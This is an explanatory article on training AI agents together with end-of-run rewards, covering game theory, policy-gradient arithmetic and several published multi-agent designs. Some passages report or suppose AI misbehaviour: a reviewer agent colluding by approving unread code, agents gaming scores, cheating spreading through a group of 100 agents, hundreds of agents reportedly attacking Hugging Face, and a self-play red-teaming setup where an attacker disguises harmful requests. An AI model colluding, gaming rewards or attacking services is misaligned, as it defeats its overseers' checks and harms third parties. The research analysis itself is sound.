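# Training AI systems together with a reward at the end of the run: dynamics, attractor states, collusion and gaming

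## What it means to train several AI systems together and reward them at the end

Multi-agent training is a branch of machine learning in which two or more AI systems act in a shared environment and each learns from the outcome. AI systems that act, rather than only answer, are usually called agents. Multi-agent training extends reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, a program scores the results, and the system's internal numbers are adjusted to make actions with good scores more likely. Researchers first studied it with small programs that played simple games. They now also apply it to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can bargain, vote, write code and send each other messages. The score often comes only at the end, because no one knows until then who won the game or whether the code works. Agents trained this way may learn to help one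 another, to cheat one another, or to cheat whoever set the task. The result depends largely on whether the score rewards them for the same outcomes and on which behaviors the learning tends to settle into.

### One run, from the first message to the new weights

Two copies of a language model, Alice and Bob, negotiate over ten coins in each of ten rounds. The rules follow Trust-and-Split, an environment that Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Each round, each copy receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The copy with the winning hand scores 10 points for every coin it gets, and the other scores 1 point per coin. Each copy sends one message, in which it may disclose its hand or lie about it. Then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to ten or less, each copy gets what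 it claimed; otherwise, the program divides the coins in proportion to the claims. The program then reveals the hands and the claims before the next round begins.

Suppose that each copy holds the winning hand in five of the ten rounds. If both always tell the truth and leave all the coins to the holder of the winning hand, each finishes with 500 points. If both always claim everything, they split the coins evenly every time and finish with 275 each. If Alice always claims everything while Bob stays honest, Alice finishes with 525 and Bob with 250. Claiming everything therefore gives a copy 25 more points whichever of these two fixed habits the other has, but when both do it, each finishes with 225 fewer points than if both had been honest.

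After the tenth round, the training program adds up the points and adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces. The adjustment makes messages and claims from runs with high totals more probable and those from runs with low totals less probable. The next run then starts with slightly different negotiators.

A *run*, or episode, is one complete play of an environment from start to finish. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and in a language model the weights encode it. An *end-of-run reward*, or terminal reward, is a score that arrives only when the run is over. Piche and colleagues record points round by round, so their algorithm can connect a claim with what came after it. With a pure end-of-run reward, the algorithm gets one number for ten rounds of talk and claims and has to work out which of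 them earned it, a problem called *credit assignment*.

A single reward at the end of a run can give models little to learn from. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) trained models on games in which players with secret roles talk, form suspicions and vote. Models trained directly on the final win or loss did not reliably become good at these games, and Yu and Li conclude that the result of the game is a sparse and noisy signal. Play improved when they added signals for reading other players and for influencing them, and trained agents on the same side together.

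Because Alice and Bob are copies of one model, the coin game is also an example of *self-play*, training a model against or alongside copies of itself. Alice could instead face an older version of itself, or a different model whose weights never change. The setup is fundamentally different from ordinary training only when the other side learns too. Bob's behavior is part of Alice's environment, and it changes from one batch of runs to the next, partly in response to Alice.

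The mathematical description of such a situation is a *Markov game*. It consists of:

- a set of possible states (in the coin game, the hands and everything that the copies have said and claimed so far);
- the actions open to each agent in each state;
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state, once all agents have acted;
- a separate reward function for each agent;
- a probability distribution over starting states.

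Each agent's objective is the expected sum of its own rewards, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. If the only reward comes at the end of the run, every term in that sum except the last is zero. The expectation depends on every agent's policy, so Alice's best policy is undefined until Bob's is specified. *Naive multi-agent training* ignores this dependence and updates each agent on its own reward as if the others were a fixed part of the environment. It is the obvious place to start because it can use any method for training a single agent.

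### Three ways to relate the rewards

A designer can turn the coin game into three different games by changing only what goes into the final score. The totals below follow from the splitting rule, again with five winning hands each.

| Behaviour over ten rounds | Each scores its own points | Both score the sum | Each scores its own points minus the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 500 and 500 | 1,000 each | 0 and 0 |
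| Alice greedy, Bob honest | 525 and 250 | 775 each | +275 and −275 |
| Both greedy | 275 and 275 | 550 each | 0 and 0 |

When each copy's reward is its own points minus the other's, the rewards are *opposed*. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and honesty towards the opponent earns nothing. When both copies are rewarded with the sum of their points, the reward is *shared*, and they form a team for which greed is a mistake. When each copy is rewarded only for its own points, the game is *mixed-motive*, because the copies can gain by cooperating but also by taking points from each other.

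Real environments can combine these relations. In a hidden-role game, players on the same side share a reward, while the two sides have opposed rewards. Mixed motives can also arise without anyone designing them. Piche and colleagues mention an accident in which web crawlers were collecting training data for language models from small code-hosting sites. Each crawler had reason to download as much as it could, and together they overloaded some of the sites and took them offline.

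The standard simple example of a mixed-motive game is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing each other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always scores higher, earning 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who follow that reasoning therefore get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. A game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does, is a *social dilemma*. The coin game with separate scores is also a social dilemma, because its scores of 525, 500, 275 and 250 correspond, in order, to 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma.

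Mutual defection is also the only *Nash equilibrium* of the prisoner's dilemma when the players meet once. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The definition requires only this stability, so an equilibrium can be the worst joint result in the game. When the players meet repeatedly, they can use more strategies. One is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who both use it collect 3 points every round.

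### Attractors in training and in conversation

An *attractor* is a pattern of behaviour to which a process returns from many starting points, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever it is released. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its *basin of attraction*. In work on language models, the word "attractor" is used for two processes that are easy to confuse.

Training changes a model's policy by updating its weights over many runs, and after enough runs its behaviour may stop changing much. If models that began quite differently all end up greedy, greed is an attractor of that training process. Piche and colleagues report this pattern for several families of models under naive multi-agent training.

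During a conversation, a model's weights stay fixed and only the transcript changes. Each message becomes part of the text the next one is generated from, so a slight shift in tone can reinforce itself. If two copies of a model drifted into exchanging compliments whether they started with tax law or football, that would be an attractor of the conversation. It would end with the conversation, because a new one starts with an empty transcript. A training attractor stays in the weights and so carries over into everything the model does later. Evidence for either kind is therefore not evidence for the other, though training can change where a model's conversations drift.

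### Cooperation, collusion and gaming

*Cooperation* is behaviour that leaves the agents better off together, such as sending truthful messages in the coin game and making claims that send the coins to the copy with the winning hand. *Collusion* is cooperation at the expense of a third party or against the intent of the designer. For example, two programs that set prices for rival petrol stations collude at drivers' expense when both keep prices high. The developer can also be the injured party. If one agent writes code, another reviews it, and both are rewarded when the review is favourable, the reviewer can earn them both the reward by approving the code without reading it.

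*Gaming* means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and an agent can do it alone. Suppose a programmer forgot to limit claims in the coin game to ten. Under the proportional rule, an agent that claimed 1,000 coins against an honest claim of ten would receive 9.9 of the ten coins, and its total would rise even though its bargaining had not improved.

When AI systems work in a group, gaming can spread between them. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes a Google DeepMind paper in which 100 agents worked on maths problems. Some of them began to cheat, the cheating suddenly spread through the group, and other agents tried to counter it. Whether this also counts as collusion depends on whether the cheating agents helped one another or merely copied a trick that worked.

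### Why developers want it

One attraction of training AI systems together is that the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. A model learns little more from a fixed set of problems once it can solve them all, but a copy of itself remains an equal opponent. Noam Brown, who built poker programs that beat top professionals and has worked at OpenAI since 2023, described the precedent in a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. DeepMind's Go programs first learned from human games, then gained from more computation per move, and finally went far past human level through self-play. Language models had been through the first two stages, so many people expected self-play to be the third.

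Brown doubted it. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, and in such games, he said, self-play converges to a policy that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, that policy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. Outside two-player zero-sum games, that defensive policy is no longer what anyone wants. Brown had run into this problem in Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, where he had to replace the equilibrium methods that had worked in poker with methods that model the other players and adapt to them. *Lecture 06* (2025), a set of notes on a talk Brown gave that October, lists self-play as something language models still lacked.

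Teamwork is a separate motive, and the practical case for it is strong. In a podcast interview on 17 September (Patel 2026, *Noam Brown*), Brown said that models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so it helps to have many agents think at once. The occasion was OpenAI's announcement that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Brown conceded that a group is less efficient than one agent with the whole context, and that the science of groups this large is poor.

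People disagree about how much the group contributes beyond speed. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, Brown gives the multi-agent method less than 10 percent of the credit for Navier–Stokes and gives most of it to the underlying model. The same article cites a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had ample time. Brown bases his longer-range hope on human history rather than on such comparisons. He told Latent Space that Stone Age humans had the same brains as people who build semiconductors, and he attributed the difference to thousands of years of cooperation and competition among very many people. He hopes that billions of AI systems might build up something similar.

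Another motive for training systems together is to improve their conduct. Softmax, a research lab that runs online leagues in which people's coding agents play with and against each other, objects that today's systems train on "static, single-player problem sets" although real situations are social and keep changing. It aims for what it calls organic alignment, a process in which agents learn when to share goals and how to form larger wholes, as cells form organisms. Piche and colleagues also argue that training in isolation leaves agents unprepared for others with different goals. But in their experiments, training models alongside others was not enough to improve them, and naive multi-agent training in social dilemmas eroded cooperative habits that some models had at the start. If social environments do teach better conduct, much of the effect must come from the reward and the learning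 rule.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

In June 2025 Brown told Latent Space that his team was interested in both the collaborative and the competitive side of multi-agent work, but he declined to describe its methods. He said earlier approaches had relied too much on heuristics and too little on methods that would scale. He had also come to think that a sufficiently capable model develops an understanding of other agents on its own, so developers don't need to build in an explicit model of them.

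Understanding AI, drawing on several interviews from September 2026, reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to pursue objectives together. Brown called this behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from peers disrupted their work.

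OpenAI trains AI systems jointly, according to Brown, a researcher there who works on it. The phrase "objectives together" suggests a shared score, perhaps one that arrives at the end of the task, but Brown's reported remarks do not confirm this. They also leave open whether the agents in a group are copies of one model and whether OpenAI uses anything beyond naive multi-agent training. There is less public evidence about Anthropic. Understanding AI cites the company's figures on how Claude Opus 5.5 performs as a team of up to 100 agents, which shows that Anthropic runs agents together but not whether it trains them together.

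In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents organised themselves into teams and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Understanding AI attributes this behaviour to the agents' multi-agent training. That is plausible, since the behaviour resembles what Brown says the training encourages, but confirming it would require a comparison with models that had not had the training. According to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese summary of the Patel interview, Brown blames the models' goals rather than the multi-agent design. He says that agents that cooperate well can apply that skill to the right task or collectively optimise the wrong reward.

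## How the environments are built and how the final score becomes a learning signal

Brown declined to describe OpenAI's methods, but several research groups have published theirs, including Prime Intellect, a company that releases open-source training software. Their environments differ in who plays and what earns a score, but all of these groups change the weights with *policy gradients*, a family of methods whose basic arithmetic can be done by hand.

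### From four finished runs to new weights

Give Alice and Bob a joint programming task. Alice writes a function that finds the dates in a text, and Bob writes a function that sorts the text by those dates. Either of them may forget that a text can contain no dates at all. When both have finished, the training program tests the combined code and gives the pair one end-of-run reward: 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The tests pass only if both functions cope with a text without dates. In this example each agent has its own weights. The program collects four runs of the same task:

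| Run | Alice | Bob | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | careful | careful | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | careless | careful | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | careless | careless | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | careful | careful | 1 | +1 |

The *advantage* measures how much better an action turned out than the average expected in that situation. To calculate it, the program needs an estimate of the expected score, called a *baseline*. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, takes the baseline from a group of runs that began at the same point. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, apply its rule to runs of many turns:

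advantage of a run = (its score − the group's mean score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

The scores 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A successful run therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and a failed run has −1. If all four runs had passed, every score would have equaled the mean, and the program would have learned nothing from them.

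The program then computes, for each action, the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. It multiplies this gradient by the advantage, averages over the runs and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. A negative advantage reverses the direction and makes the action less likely. In a language model, an action is a message made of *tokens*, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time, and the log-probability of the message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

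The whole calculation can be shown with a model that has a single weight, θ, and is careful with probability p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, p is 0.5, and the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p = +0.5 for a careful choice and −p = −0.5 for a careless one. Alice was careful in the two successful runs and careless in the two failures, so the gradient times the advantage is +0.5 in all four runs. With a step size of 1, Alice's θ rises to 0.5, and its probability of being careful rises from 50% to 62%.

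Bob's products are +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5, which average 0.25, so Bob's probability rises only to 56%. The negative product comes from run 2, in which Bob was careful but Alice's mistake gave them both a low score.

Real training programs limit this update. *Clipping* restricts how far one batch of runs can change the probability of a token, and many programs penalise a model for drifting far from its original version. Programs also differ in their baselines. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the final score from any point in a run.

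### One score for thousands of tokens

Run 2 is a minimal example of credit assignment, with two agents and two choices. A real transcript contains far more text that had no effect on the result. If Alice wrote its code comments in capital letters in runs 1 and 4, the update would reinforce capital letters as much as careful code. This accidental preference fades only after enough runs in which capitals appear equally often in successes and failures.

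*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), an open-source collection of training environments, compares several definitions of an action. If every token is an action, a run has thousands of steps, and nobody can say how much credit each one deserves. If every response is an action, the steps are meaningful, but a group comparison at each step requires several continuations from every turn. Sampling four continuations at each of ten turns produces more than a million endings. Most developers therefore treat the whole interaction as one action and apply GRPO to it. This takes less computation, but it gives a good design decision in the second turn the same advantage as a blunder in the ninth.

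It also removes a standard way to reward speed. The *discount factor*, written γ, is the number that multiplies a reward once for every turn separating it from an action. With γ = 0.9, a success on the sixth turn counts as 0.59 when crediting the first turn, and a success on the fifteenth counts as 0.23. With γ = 1, both count as 1. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, with "higher" or "lower" as the only feedback. The best strategy is to halve the range each time, which takes about 5.6 guesses. Lower values of γ led to fewer guesses, and the model learned the halving strategy only when γ was below 1. GRPO over whole interactions fixes γ at 1, so its users have instead adjusted the maximum number of turns by trial and error.

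In a comparison across eight environments, GRPO did well on single-turn reasoning puzzles but fell behind on number guessing and Sudoku, where the environment gives points at every turn. The gap was smaller in tasks with fewer such points. The result is weaker evidence against GRPO when the only reward comes at the end, because a method that assigns credit turn by turn then has no intermediate points to use. A critic can supply estimates for those turns if it learns to predict well. PPO, which trains a critic, had the best result on Sudoku but did poorly on Minesweeper. Liu and colleagues link the poor result to the difficulty of training an accurate critic.

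### The Echo Trap

Training on such a signal can also make a model worse. Wang and colleagues trained small models, one agent at a time, on four tasks: choosing between two gambles, solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, crossing a slippery grid called Frozen Lake, and using a simulated web shop. In the gambling task and Sokoban, the models improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training, they reasoned about the gambles in varied ways, but later they repeated the same fixed wording. Wang and colleagues named this collapse the *Echo Trap*, in which training reinforces a phrasing that once came with a reward until it crowds out all others.

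A drop in the spread of scores within a group was often an early warning that the average score would fall. On Frozen Lake under PPO, the spread fell sharply at step 40, while the average score didn't fall until about step 90. In the gambling task, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70 and the average score peaked at step 120. The gradients began to spike at step 170, after which recovery was unlikely.

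The GRPO formula gives one reason to worry when the spread of rewards shrinks. Wang and colleagues used groups of 16 runs. If 15 succeed and one fails, each success has an advantage of +0.26 and the failure has −3.87, so the failure carries as much weight as all the successes combined. This cannot fully explain the collapse, since models collapsed under PPO too.

Their remedy is to train only on the starting situations where the model's scores vary most. On Frozen Lake under PPO, keeping the top 75 percent of these situations delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it in their experiment.

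A related problem, the shortening of the model's written reasoning, was harder to fix. In Sokoban, the reasoning shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 90 within 200 steps. Wang and colleagues presume that the cause is the sparse, delayed reward, which is the same for a success whether the reasoning before it was sound or incoherent. In the gambling task, the reasoning shrank more slowly when the correct choice was counterintuitive.

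### Win or loss against a copy

The simplest source of a final score is a game with a winner. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature form of poker) and a bargaining game. Every move earns 0 until the game ends. Then the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. All three games are zero-sum. They are also short, which probably makes the result alone more informative than in the hidden-role games of Yu and Li.

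The aim was to test whether practice at games improves reasoning elsewhere. Training on three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights and no training as an assistant, from 34.0% to 44.5% across eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, so the other two games added about one point. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it to 39.7%.

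Models with more prior training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a model that already had extensive reasoning training improved by 1.4. Plausibly, the games mainly drew out abilities that other training would also have drawn out.

The model's reasoning improved more in self-play, where its opponent also improved, than in training against a fixed Gemini model. Against Gemini, it went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit that one opponent's habits. In self-play, its win rate against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%, because the opponent was improving too.

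### One score for a team, or a score for each debater

In a team, the other copy is a partner. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives all agents one joint reward. The method subtracts the group's mean score, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the standard deviation, so scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 become advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Every agent updates its own weights with the same advantage, so each faces the problem Bob had in run 2.

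In one of their experiments, two models summarised a Reddit post without seeing each other's text, one in a short paragraph and the other in detail. The program scored the pair on the lengths of the summaries, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words. Training raised the score to 94.5% of its maximum, from 23.2% for untrained models working in parallel, which shows that the method can optimise a joint score. The result is little evidence of the summaries' quality, since no part of the score checks them against the post.

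Their programming experiment is a better test. One model wrote a helper function and the other wrote a main function. Their joint score rose in levels for having both functions present, valid syntax, and passed tests, with a bonus if the main function used the helper. On problems chosen because they could be divided, a trained pair with one attempt passed 71.2% of the tests. A pair trained for two turns, with error messages and a second attempt, passed 75.0%. A single trained model of roughly the pair's combined size passed 66.7%.

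On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the pair with one attempt passed 61.6%, slightly fewer than a single untrained model. Many of those problems are too small to divide. Some pairs settled on a main function that only wrapped the helper, which the program can count as cooperation even though the pair hasn't divided the work.

In *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025), each agent gets its own reward instead of a single team score. The agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise over several turns. A verifier, a separate model trained to estimate whether an answer is correct, scores every answer. An agent's reward for a turn combines the score for its own answer with the average score of all agents' answers in later turns, which count less the further away they are.

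Suppose there are three turns and no discount. If an agent's first answer scores 0.2 and the group then averages 0.8 in both later turns, the agent receives (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.6. If its first answer scores 0.9 and the group then averages 0.3 in both later turns, it receives 0.5. The rule thus gives credit for a wrong answer that helps the others, and it still gives agents different rewards when their own answers differ.

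Training with MAPoRL improved how the models used discussion. Models trained on language puzzles and then tested on school mathematics went from 67.7% to 72.0% correct over three turns of debate, while untrained models fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. When Park and colleagues gave models a question without any discussion, the trained models did no better than the original. Training a model to imitate the best tenth of recorded debates lowered its accuracy after discussion by about 11 points.

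### Attacker and defender

A zero-sum score can also be used for safety training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. The defender answers, and automatic classifiers judge whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal.

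With both parts of the reward set to 1 point, the defender gets +1 for a harmless response and −1 for a harmful one. It also gets +1 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and −1 for doing the opposite. A defender that refuses everything therefore gets 2 points on each harmful request and 0 on each harmless one, where a helpful answer would have earned 2. The attacker gets the negative of these points, plus a bonus for preserving the intent of the original request. Both roles also get a bonus for correct formatting. These bonuses make the total reward only approximately zero-sum.

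Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives only safe answers. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always earns zero. If some prompt could push the defender's reward below zero, the attacker would use it, but then the defender would gain by refusing, so the two would not be at an equilibrium. "Safe" here means rated safe by the reward model. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training reaches the equilibrium.

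In the experiments, self-play reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95% on models that already had safety training. Its attacks were also 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a defender with fixed weights. That attacker drifted into repeating a few themes.

### Proposers, solvers and judges

Agents can also produce the tasks. Prime Intellect's *Multi-Agent Systems in PRIME-RL*, published in August 2026, describes a *proposer* that receives a topic and writes a problem, and a group of *solvers*, four by default, that attempt it. Each solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate r, the fraction of solvers that succeed:

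proposer's reward = 4r(1 − r)

| Solvers that succeed | r | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |

A problem that nobody solves also earns 0. The rule is closely related to the group baseline, because r(1 − r) is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of scores that are either 0 or 1. The factor of 4 makes the maximum 1. The proposer therefore earns most for problems on which solvers' scores differ most, which are the problems GRPO can learn from. Wang and colleagues select their starting situations by the same kind of measure, but with a fixed filter. However, a solve rate of one half doesn't prove that a problem is good, because solvers can also split evenly on an ambiguous question.

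An earlier design, described in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), used a simpler rule that failed more severely. It rewarded the proposer with the negative of the solver's average score, so the proposer earned most when the solver did worst, even if the problem was meaningless. In some experiments the game degenerated. For example, the solver answered most requests with Python code, useful or not, because the reward model gave such answers high scores. Kuba and colleagues added a rating of the exchange's quality to both rewards, which kept the training going but meant the game was no longer zero-sum.

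*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from single problems to complete environments. A *designer* writes a program that runs a multi-turn task, along with a hint. The designer's reward is the solver's reward with the hint minus its reward without it. If the solver earns 0.9 with the hint and 0.3 without, the designer gets 0.6. If the task is trivial or the hint doesn't help, the designer gets about 0. A model with 30 billion weights scored 5.3 points higher on average across eight tests when trained this way than when trained on the best fixed set of environments. SPADE also gave the designer source documents and a memory of earlier environments, so the reward rule accounts for only part of this gain.

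Automatic software tests sometimes check for one implementation detail and fail a valid solution that lacks it. In Prime Intellect's judge-solver design, a second agent, the *judge*, does the scoring instead. After the solver finishes, the judge explores the code, examines the failed tests and can overrule them. Developers choose which roles learn, so the judge can keep fixed weights or train alongside the solver. The same software supports a simulated user that talks with an assistant. By default, only the assistant learns, and its score depends on the original task.

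### Why each role needs its own comparison group

How informative an advantage is depends on the baseline it is measured against. Suppose a win scores +1, a loss scores −1, and the first player in a game wins 70% of the time and loses the rest. The first player's average score is +0.4, and the second player's is −0.4. The average over both roles is 0, so a shared baseline gives every win an advantage of +1. The update then rewards the first player for moving first and penalizes the second player for moving second. With a separate baseline for each role, a win has an advantage of +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second.

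The two baselines would produce the same average update over infinitely many runs. A baseline that does not depend on the chosen action cancels out of that average because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one. But in a finite batch, the wrong baseline adds noise that can do lasting damage.

SPIRAL keeps a running average of the score for each game and role as a baseline. When Liu and colleagues removed these baselines, the model's responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within a couple of hundred steps, and its average on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the baselines, responses stayed above 1,000 characters and the average rose from 40% to 47%. Self-RedTeam normalises advantages within each role for a similar reason, and Liu and colleagues found this critical when one model learns from opposed rewards.

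In proposer-solver training, attempts must also be grouped by problem. If three of four solvers succeed on an easy problem and one of four on a hard problem, the mean over all eight attempts is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5 before any scaling. The advantages for the four attempts at the hard problem then sum to −1, and the update discourages, on balance, whatever the solvers wrote there. If the program compares only attempts at the same problem, those advantages sum to zero, and the one success on the hard problem gets +0.75. Prime Intellect's variant of GRPO compares solvers on the same problem with one another, and proposals from the same topic with one another.

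PettingLLMs, another open-source training framework, forms groups by agent and by turn. One of its experiments shows how specialised roles can become. Two small models, one writing code and the other using tools, learned together to plan paths on a grid and reached 96% accuracy. When the trained models swapped roles, accuracy fell to 6%.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who gets a score | On what | When |
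|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL, by Liu and colleagues | Both players, with opposite signs | Win, draw or loss | At the end of the game |
| Team reward, by Liu and colleagues | All agents, with one joint score | Rules applied to the joint text, or checks and tests of the joint code | After each joint turn; once if there is only one turn |
| MAPoRL, by Park and colleagues | Each debater separately | Its own answer and the group's later answers | At every turn, with later turns included |
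| Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues | Attacker and defender, with mostly opposite scores | Harmfulness and appropriate refusal, plus format and faithfulness to the request | After the defender's answer |
| Proposer and solver, by Prime Intellect | Each solver; the proposer | Correct answer; 4r(1 − r) | After each attempt; after all attempts |
| Language Self-Play, by Kuba and colleagues | Solver; proposer | Quality of the answer; the solver's low average plus a quality rating | After a group of answers |
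| SPADE, by Liu and colleagues | Solver; designer | Success in the task; gap between results with and without a hint | After the solver's runs |
| Judge and solver, by Prime Intellect | Solver | The judge's verdict | After the judge inspects the finished work |
| Simulated user, by Prime Intellect | Assistant only, by default | The original task | After the conversation |

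## What game theory predicts from the timing and form of the final score

The agents' incentives to cooperate or cheat depend on what the final score counts and on whether they know when the run will end. Postponing the score to the end of the run adds no new incentive to do either. Game theorists analyze these incentives by looking for Nash equilibria, which are points where training could settle, though it may not reach them.

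### When a late score leaves the game unchanged

Suppose Alice and Bob play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The training program can award points after every round or give each player a single score at the end. If that score is the sum of the player's points, any sequence of moves leads to the same total either way, so the best reply to any strategy is the same, and so are the equilibria.

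This holds only if the players have the same information in both cases. If the program showed agents their points after each round, the points could reveal something hidden, such as the other side's hand in the coin game. It also holds only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, a point in round ten counts 0.39 times as much as a point in round one. A plain sum counts them equally, which gives the agents more reason to care about late rounds.

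Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved a more general result. A designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state of the game and zero to the end state. Whenever play moves from state s to state s′, the player receives an extra reward:

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no player can affect that. Every strategy's total reward shifts by the same amount, so the Nash equilibria don't change.

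With γ = 1 and the points so far as the potential, the rule turns an end-of-run reward into payment by the round. Here it is for a player who earns 3, 3 and 5 points in a run of three rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-run reward | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Potential after the round | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Extra reward | +3 | +3 | −6 |
| Total paid | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Lu and colleagues also proved a converse, that an extra reward without this form may change the equilibria of some games. For example, a bonus of 3 points for every cooperative move makes cooperation worth 6 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, so cooperation beats defection in both cases. A designer may want this change, but the agents are then no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

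The delay does change the learning signal. Lu and colleagues give the example of a soccer game in which players get credit only after a goal, and learn slowly because so many moves precede it. Later methods are designed to speed up learning without changing the equilibria. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides one end-of-run team reward among agents and time steps, and relies on the same theorem. *ARMS* (2026) reshapes sparse rewards automatically under a similar guarantee.

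The guarantee covers the set of equilibria but not which of them the agents learn. *ARMS* presents evidence that more exploration keeps agents from settling too early on poor behaviour, so two reward schemes with identical equilibria can still lead agents to learn different behaviour.

### Wins and thresholds

A final score other than the sum can change the game completely. The table gives Alice's reward first, then Bob's, for three ways the ten rounds could go.

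| What happens | Sum of points | 1 for the higher total, 0.5 for a tie | 1 for at least 25 points | 1 for at least 31 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 30, 30 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice defects once, in round ten | 32, 27 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Both always defect | 10, 10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Rewarding the player with the higher total makes the game zero-sum. A tie at thirty points each is then worth no more than a tie at ten, and one defection is enough to win.

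A threshold can encourage either cooperation or rivalry. If each player needs 25 points, two cooperators both get the maximum reward, and neither gains anything from defecting at the end. If each needs 31, the players become rivals because they cannot both reach the threshold. Together they can earn at most 6 points in a round, or 60 in a run. A designer who raises the threshold only to make the task harder could turn cooperation into rivalry by accident.

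### Why a known last round undermines cooperation

Return to the plain sum, and suppose that Bob plays tit-for-tat. Alice's total depends on when it starts to defect:

| Alice's strategy | Alice's points |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 |
| Defect in round 10 only | 32 |
| Defect in rounds 9 and 10 | 30 |
| Defect in rounds 8 to 10 | 28 |
| Always defect | 14 |

Bob can respond to a defection only in the next round, so he can't respond to one in round ten. Alice's best strategy is therefore to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect.

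But Bob can work this out as well, and will also defect in round ten. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens, cooperating in round nine earns nothing later. Cooperating through round nine now gives Alice 28 points, and defecting from round nine gives it 30. The same reasoning then applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round, so both players defect throughout and finish with 10 points each. This is *backward induction*. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, note that every Nash equilibrium of this game leads to defection in every round, for any fixed number of rounds.

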